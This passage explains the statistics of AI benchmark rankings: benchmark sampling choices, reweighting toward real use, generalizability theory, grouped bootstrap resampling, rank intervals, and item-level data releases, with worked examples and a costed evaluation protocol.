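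Publishers of school tests can calculate these lines from the scores of thousands of pupils. With only ten models per group and a correlation of 0.9 between the two tests, each group's line would have a standard error of about 2 points even where it is most precise. The 3-point differences in the example could therefore easily be due to chance.

### How benchmark authors choose their items

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Many used convenience sampling, which means choosing whatever items are easy to get. It was the only method for 12.3% of the benchmarks, and another 27.0% used it in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

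Bean and colleagues cite the AIME mathematics competition as an example of how a convenient source can mislead. The competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

A random sample represents only the collection from which the researchers drew it, so random sampling alone does not ensure that a test represents the intended use. One benchmark in the review tested whether models could rewrite informal passages formally, using passages sampled at random from a database of academic papers. Its results apply to academic writing, and someone who wants a model to tidy up business emails would still have to compare those emails with the academic passages.

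The review also found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) warns that reported differences between models could therefore be due to chance. Without item-level error estimates, readers also cannot tell whether a model's lead after reweighting is due to chance.

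These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some that buyers may follow closely.

In 2024, Ailem and colleagues studied how benchmark rankings change when prompts do not all count equally. They tested between 8 and 14 models on each of four benchmarks. The models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now long out of date. In one experiment, they grouped prompts on which the models tended to succeed or fail together, then changed the weights within each group or kept only one prompt from each. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking.

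In another experiment, the researchers gave every prompt a random weight and repeated this 100,000 times. On ANLI, about half of the weightings reversed the order of the top two models. On a benchmark of news summaries, almost none reversed the order of any two models.

The ANLI result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. Giving each prompt its own random weight has nearly the same effect as drawing a new random sample of prompts, and statisticians use this method (the Bayesian bootstrap) to estimate sampling error. A real change of use instead shifts weight from one whole kind of question to another, so it can reverse a lead many standard errors wide, as it did for the benefits office.

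### Benchmarks compared with real use

More recent studies compare what benchmarks contain with what people ask or do. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that the humanities and social sciences make up more than half of the questions in MMLU but only 25.5% of those on Arena, where visitors write their own questions. Benchmark names are a poor guide to such differences, since about 65% of the English items the study examined fell outside their benchmark's advertised subjects.

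*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with real conversations between users and AI models. The benchmarks focused on science and looking up facts, while users more often wanted practical knowledge and structured explanations.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used an AI model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to American occupations. Human annotators agreed with about nine in ten of the matches in a sample of 90. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American jobs. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark tasks they analysed and law 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

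These comparisons of content show where evaluators should write new tasks, but they do not by themselves show that a ranking is wrong. If the best programming agent were also the best at management and law, the shortage of management and legal tasks would not affect first place. Checking this would require separate scores for each kind of work, and the management and legal scores would be very imprecise because they would rest on so few tasks.

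### Weights as a choice of values

The number of jobs in each occupation is only one possible target. People may use AI for programming far more often than the number of programmers suggests, so a benchmark could misrepresent employment and still represent AI use fairly well. A government worried about job losses and a company choosing an assistant could both be right to want different weights.

Suppose the benefits office's letters did match the benchmark, with 80% asking about a rule. A clerk needs three minutes to answer a rule question and 30 minutes to work out an amount. Model A leads by 8 points if every letter counts equally, but if every minute of staff time counts equally, rule questions carry only 29% of the weight and Model B leads by 10. The office has to decide whether it cares more about the number of residents who get a correct answer or the hours it saves, and it can't settle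 that by counting more letters.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, reports an unweighted score, a score weighted by the human labour each task takes, and a score weighted by each task's estimated price, so readers can choose among them. *JobBench* (2026) objects that workplace benchmarks usually select tasks for their economic value, which frames AI mainly as a replacement for workers.

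A turning point can also help with value judgments. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Huang subtracted a penalty for cost from each system's success rate. The preferred system switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the cheaper o4-mini once a dollar per task counted for more than about 5 percentage points of success. A buyer can therefore choose between them by judging whether a dollar per task matters more or less than that, without putting an exact price on a failed task.

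### Missing items, private data and unlisted traits

Reweighting can exclude items that have no counterpart in the target use by giving them a weight of zero, but it cannot add items that the benchmark lacks. If a tenth of the letters come with a photograph of a form and the benchmark has no photographs, reweighting cannot show which model reads the photographs best. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) makes the same point about medical prediction, where weighting cannot make up for kinds of patients missing from the data.

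A gap in the test sample may affect only one model. Huang analysed a set of web agent results in which Llama 3.3 had no runs on the visual tasks. Huang could compare all four agents only by leaving those tasks out, so the resulting ranking does not apply to someone who needs an agent for visual tasks.

The data for the comparison are often unavailable. AI companies hold large records of what people ask, but the conversations are private, so outside researchers mostly work with public collections whose users may be unusual. An organisation can study its own records instead. Calculating a benchmark score for each type of item requires the result for every item, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticises evaluators for routinely discarding these results after calculating the averages. The paper's OpenEval archive contains 10.7 million responses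 from 444 models, although some of its datasets cover as few as 11 models.

Even a sample that matches the target on every listed trait can mislead. Suppose again that 80% of the office's letters ask about a rule, as in the benchmark. Model A scores 90% on the benchmark's rule questions, averaging 94% on short ones and 54% on long, rambling ones, which make up a tenth of the total. Model B scores 75% on both. If half of the residents who ask about a rule write long letters, Model A's score on rule questions falls to 74% and its overall score to about 71%. Model B still scores 76% overall, so it is the better choice. The office would miss this when comparing the benchmark with its letters because it never listed length as a trait.

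The best check is to test the leading models on a random sample of real letters. With 200 letters, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores would be about 3 points. The office had expected Model A to lead by 8 points and would probably find it about 5 behind, a difference too large to be due to chance. Reading the letters that Model A got wrong should then show that most were long.

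## How can one estimate how far a ranking would move under other conditions?

The benefits office could test the leading models on its own letters because it has one kind of question and one way of running the models. A leaderboard's readers use many programs, prompts and tasks, and nobody can test every combination. Evaluators can instead test a sample of combinations and measure how much the gaps between models vary across them. They can then use that variation to estimate how the ranking would change under untested combinations of the same kind.

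### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, every model runs under every combination of the chosen conditions. Four scaffolds and four benchmarks make 16 runs per model, or 160 runs for ten models. Testing each combination in three question formats would triple the total to 480.

For example, if Model A leads Model B by an average of 5 points over two scaffolds, the evaluator can see whether the difference is stable, with A ahead by 5 under each, or whether A leads by 12 under one and trails by 2 under the other.

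With several scaffolds and benchmarks, the differences between models have four parts, each measured as a variance (the average squared distance from the mean):

- *Vm* is the variance of the stable differences, which would remain if one averaged over all scaffolds and benchmarks of these kinds.
- *Vms* is the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold.
- *Vmb* is the variance of the interaction between model and benchmark.
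- *Vmsb* covers whatever is specific to one combination of model, scaffold and benchmark, including noise.

The observed averages vary more than the stable differences do, because averaging does not fully remove the interactions. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, estimates the interactions from how far each result departs from what the averages predict, then subtracts their contribution from the variation in the averages.

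Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that only repeated runs can separate the last interaction from noise. Each run has to generate a new reply. Anand asked AI judges to score each answer three times and found that the service had at first returned a stored copy of the earlier reply in 99.8% of the repeats. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

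### Generalizability theory

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory behind this analysis in their 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. In a typical application, several teachers mark several essays by each pupil, and the analysis estimates how much a pupil's average mark depends on which teachers and essays the school happened to use. For AI rankings, models correspond to pupils, scaffolds to teachers, and benchmarks to essays.

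The analysis has two stages. A G-study estimates the variances from a crossed design. A D-study (D for decision) then uses them to predict how dependable the averages would be with more or fewer scaffolds and benchmarks. The result is the generalizability coefficient:

*G = Vm / (Vm + Vms/ns + Vmb/nb + Vmsb/(ns × nb))*

Here *ns* is the number of scaffolds and *nb* the number of benchmarks. Suppose that the four variances are 4, 2, 8 and 8, in squared percentage points. With four scaffolds and four benchmarks:

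*G = 4 / (4 + 2/4 + 8/4 + 8/16) = 4/7 = 0.57*

The models' average scores have a variance of 7, of which 4 is stable, so G is 4/7, or about 0.57. G is also the expected correlation between these averages and those from a new set of four scaffolds and four benchmarks. If the averages follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.57 means that about 31% of model pairs would change order.

The table applies the same variances to other designs. The last column gives the smallest gap between two models' averages that would be statistically significant. This gap is 1.96 × √(2 × error), where the error is everything in the denominator except *Vm*.

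| Scaffolds | Benchmarks | Runs per model | G | Pairs reordered by a fresh set | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.57 | 31% | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 31% | 4.8 points |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 0.62 | 29% | 4.4 points |
| 12 | 4 | 48 | 0.63 | 28% | 4.2 points |
| 4 | 12 | 48 | 0.75 | 23% | 3.2 points |

Tripling the number of benchmarks helps much more than tripling the number of scaffolds, because the models' results depend more on the benchmark than on the scaffold. With four benchmarks, even an unlimited number of scaffolds could not raise G above 0.67. For a fixed number of runs, the best design makes the two interaction terms equal. Here that design has two scaffolds and eight benchmarks, and it does almost as well as 12 scaffolds and four benchmarks with a third of the runs.

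As with safety benchmarks, extra benchmarks help only readers who want an average over many kinds of work.

### Spending a budget on judges, items or prompts

Anand did such an analysis for benchmarks scored by AI judges, with judges in place of scaffolds and single items in place of benchmarks. The main panel had nine judges and 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each). On questions from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests, one judge needed 153 items to be as reliable as two judges with 30 items each, so adding the second judge cut the number of judgments by more than half.

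Asking judges to pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, helped even more. They agreed so well about the systems that one judge was enough, though this result rests on only 11 systems. The comparisons also introduced an order bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a fair test has to show each pair in both orders.

The gains from a larger design can shrink quickly. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) projects the precision of average scores on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only about 5% more at 120 times the cost.

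### Accuracy over natural rewordings

Evaluators can treat wording as part of the sample too. An ordinary benchmark gives each question only one wording, usually written by one of the same few people. Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should define a capability before estimating it. One of their definitions is a model's average accuracy over all the natural ways of wording each question.

They tried this with seven small open-weight models on eight tasks, such as finding rhymes and spotting sarcasm. For each question, they drew 20 rewordings at random from about 150 written by people and an AI model, and shuffled any answer options. For comparison, they ran the original wording 20 times. To calculate the uncertainty, they resampled the questions, keeping each question's rewordings together.

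Some scores on the original wording differed by up to 15 points from the average over rewordings, and the direction depended on the model. On the rhyming task, the original wording understated the accuracy of a Llama model and overstated that of a Qwen and a Gemma model. The new averages also had narrower confidence intervals, because a wording that happened to lower one model's score counted for only a twentieth of the question's score. The narrower intervals separated two Qwen models on the sarcasm task that were indistinguishable under the original wordings.

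On a task about cause and intention, two pairs of models changed order, and in both cases the larger model overtook a smaller one from the same family. Jo and Wilson note that one would expect this order from the models' sizes. But the task has only 146 questions, so neither order is certain.

The method assumes that the rewordings represent how people would ask. All seven models are also old and small. In a separate check on GPT-4.1 and its mini version, which are now old too, the shifts were mostly smaller, reaching about 8 points on a film recommendation task.

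### Why an interval from one setup is too narrow

Suppose Model A leads Model B by 3 points under one scaffold, and the standard error from the choice of items is 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the lead is 2 to 4 points. With the *Vms* of 2 from the earlier example, the interaction adds a variance of 2 for each model, or 4 for the lead. The standard error becomes √(0.25 + 4), or about 2.1 points, and the interval widens to −1 to 7 points.

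The narrow interval is correct for the tested scaffold, and the wide one is correct for the average over similar scaffolds. In a simulation with votes from Arena, Messing compared 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt with the average result over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 votes, the intervals contained that average only 78% of the time, and this share fell as more votes made the intervals narrower.

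The official intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0 are narrower still, because they count only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. They do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. Messing used 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six scaffolds to add the variation between tasks and between scaffolds. The resulting intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the gap between two models under one scaffold typically differs by about 5 points from their average gap across scaffolds. Models further apart in the ranking may still be distinguishable.

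One can also estimate accuracy either on a benchmark's own questions or on the wider population of similar questions. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US agency for measurement standards, distinguishes the two. In its analysis of 22 leading models, some pairs differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

### Resampling whole groups of items

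An evaluator with only one setup can still learn something about other questions from the existing results. The bootstrap, a common method, draws a new set of results at random from the old one, with replacement, so some results appear twice and others not at all. It recalculates the ranking and repeats this thousands of times. The share of repeats in which a model comes first estimates its probability of being first on another sample. (The search for the two most influential Arena votes looked for the worst case instead.)

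The estimate can change greatly depending on what the evaluator resamples. Suppose two models each score about 80% on 2,000 items, 500 from each of four subjects. Model A leads by 10 points in the first subject and 2 in the second, and trails by 1 in the third and 4 in the fourth, for an overall lead of 1.75 points. If the evaluator resamples individual items, A comes first about 97% of the time, according to Wang's rule of thumb for paired errors.

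If the evaluator resamples whole subjects, Model A ranks first in 186 of the 256 possible draws, or 73%. The first subject is missing from 32% of the draws, and Model B ranks first in most of those. The 97% applies to a reader whose questions come from the same four subjects, and the 73% to one whose questions come from different but similar subjects. The 73% is very rough because four subjects are too few for an accurate estimate.

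*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* ranks 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt variants. When the analysis treated each of a model's 570,000 answers as a separate unit, every model had a clear rank. When it treated each subject as one unit, many models overlapped, and three of them could have ranked fourth. When it treated each prompt variant as one unit, the ranks were clear again. For these models, a new set of subjects would therefore change the ranking more than a new set of prompts.

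### Rank intervals and tiers

A rank interval gives the range of places that a model could hold. To find it, the evaluator tests whether the model's score differs significantly from each other model's. The model's best place is one more than the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst place is the number of models ranked minus the number significantly worse. For example, if Model C is one of seven models, and two are significantly better and one is significantly worse, its interval runs from third to sixth.

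The evaluator has to correct for the number of tests. Seven models form 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would differ at the usual 5% level by chance. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes intervals that are valid for one model from intervals that are valid for all models at once. The first kind is enough for a developer interested only in its own model, but a leaderboard showing intervals for every model should use the second kind, which is usually wider.

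Taking a model's range of places from a bootstrap is simpler than building it from pairwise tests, but the range can leave out places that a tied model could hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, simulated leaderboards on which some models were exactly tied. The bootstrap intervals included all of a tied model's possible places only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests.

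One method gives an interval for a model's rank on a new task. It first finds the model's rank interval on each existing task, then sorts the lower and upper ends and discards the most extreme ones. It assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the old ones. For 90% coverage, with the allowance for error split evenly between the two stages, it needs at least 39 existing tasks.

Tiers are easier to read than intervals, but grouping models that do not differ significantly can lead to contradictions. Model A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A is significantly better than C. A leaderboard can avoid this by defining its top tier as every model whose rank interval includes first place.

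A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* suggests testing whether a gap exceeds a margin chosen in advance, such as 2 points. A buyer can then ignore a tiny lead that is significant only because the benchmark is very large.

### Releasing results item by item

Like reweighting, most of these calculations need the result for every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for evaluators to publish each item's content, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. The paper's OpenEval archive also stores the original item separately from the exact input the model received, so researchers can tell whether the question or the prompt changed.

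Publishing the questions makes them more likely to end up in training data. An evaluator can withhold the text and still let others run most of the checks, although finding faulty questions requires it. Grouped resampling and generalizability theory need only each score and codes identifying its model, item, group, setup and run.

In one such check, described by Truong and colleagues, researchers removed about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, as faulty. DeepSeek-R1 then rose from ninth to second of 11 models, and its score rose from 80.9% to 94.6%. The removal cannot explain the whole rise. Even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every removed item, its score would have risen only to 80.9/91.2, or 88.7%, which would have put it seventh. Corrected scoring may account for the rest, since the original scoring had accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" for the same question. Anyone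 with the results for each item could check whether it does.

### What the estimates can miss

G is very uncertain when few models are tested. If scores follow a bell curve and an evaluator tests five models, the 95% interval for the variance of the models' average scores runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. With 42 models, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate. This imprecision is a main reason Gringras's G of 0.251 for safety was very uncertain.

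The smallest detectable gap is safer to report because its formula does not contain *Vm*. In Anand's study, the interval for this gap was about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between systems was more than 100% of the estimate. G also rises when an evaluator adds much weaker models. If adding them raised *Vm* from 4 to 16 in the earlier example, G would rise from 0.57 to 0.84, but the smallest detectable gap would still be 4.8 points, so the two leaders would be no easier to tell apart.

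The chosen variations may also differ from those found in real use. Evaluators tend to pick scaffolds that are popular or easy to install, but the formula treats them as a random sample. An average for a particular company would need to weight each scaffold by how often the company uses it, as in the reweighting of question types.

Extreme variants make a ranking look more fragile than it is. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. Reaching a G of 0.8 on MT-Bench questions would take 25 judges if the analysis includes all nine, but five if it includes only the six current models.

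One bad prompt can have the same effect. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, the choice among four prompts accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in a score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran too long and were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of uncertainty due to prompt choice to 70%, so Messing excluded that prompt. Excluding the cloze prompts in the fragility grid would be harder to justify, because some evaluators use that method.

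A bias that all the tested conditions share does not appear as an interaction. If one company trained its model on practice questions for every benchmark in the design, the analysis would count the advantage as a stable difference between models. The estimates also cannot cover a condition unlike those in the sample, such as working from screenshots when all the tested scaffolds handle only text.

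### A protocol and its cost

Suppose that a leaderboard has ten models, one scaffold and four benchmarks with 1,000 items each. A single run of everything takes 40,000 answers. The evaluator could then check the ranking in this order:

| Step | Extra answers | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the conditions that differ among the intended users, and drop any that none of them would choose | None | Variants that would exaggerate the fragility |
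| 2. Save the results item by item and resample whole groups of items | None | Leads that depend on one subject or source of questions |
| 3. Rerun 100 items from each benchmark twice, with stored replies turned off | 8,000 | Noise between runs |
| 4. Run the same 400 items under three more scaffolds | 12,000 | Shifts of about 4 points or more in one model's score relative to the others |
| 5. Estimate the variances, then add scaffolds or benchmarks, whichever reduces the error more | 40,000 for each full scaffold or benchmark added | Smaller stable gaps between models |
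| 6. Leave out each scaffold in turn and predict its results from the rest | None | A scaffold that behaves unlike the others |
| 7. Publish rank intervals or tiers, with the results for each item | None | Errors that other researchers can find |

The first four steps add 50% to the cost of the original leaderboard. The fifth is much more expensive, but Messing found that a small pilot supported the same broad conclusions about where to spend effort as a study eight times larger. An evaluator can also stop early if resampling by subject leaves the two leading models nearly even, because running them under more scaffolds will not show which is better on other subjects. Finding that out would require questions from more subjects, and until someone writes them, the evaluator can report a tie.
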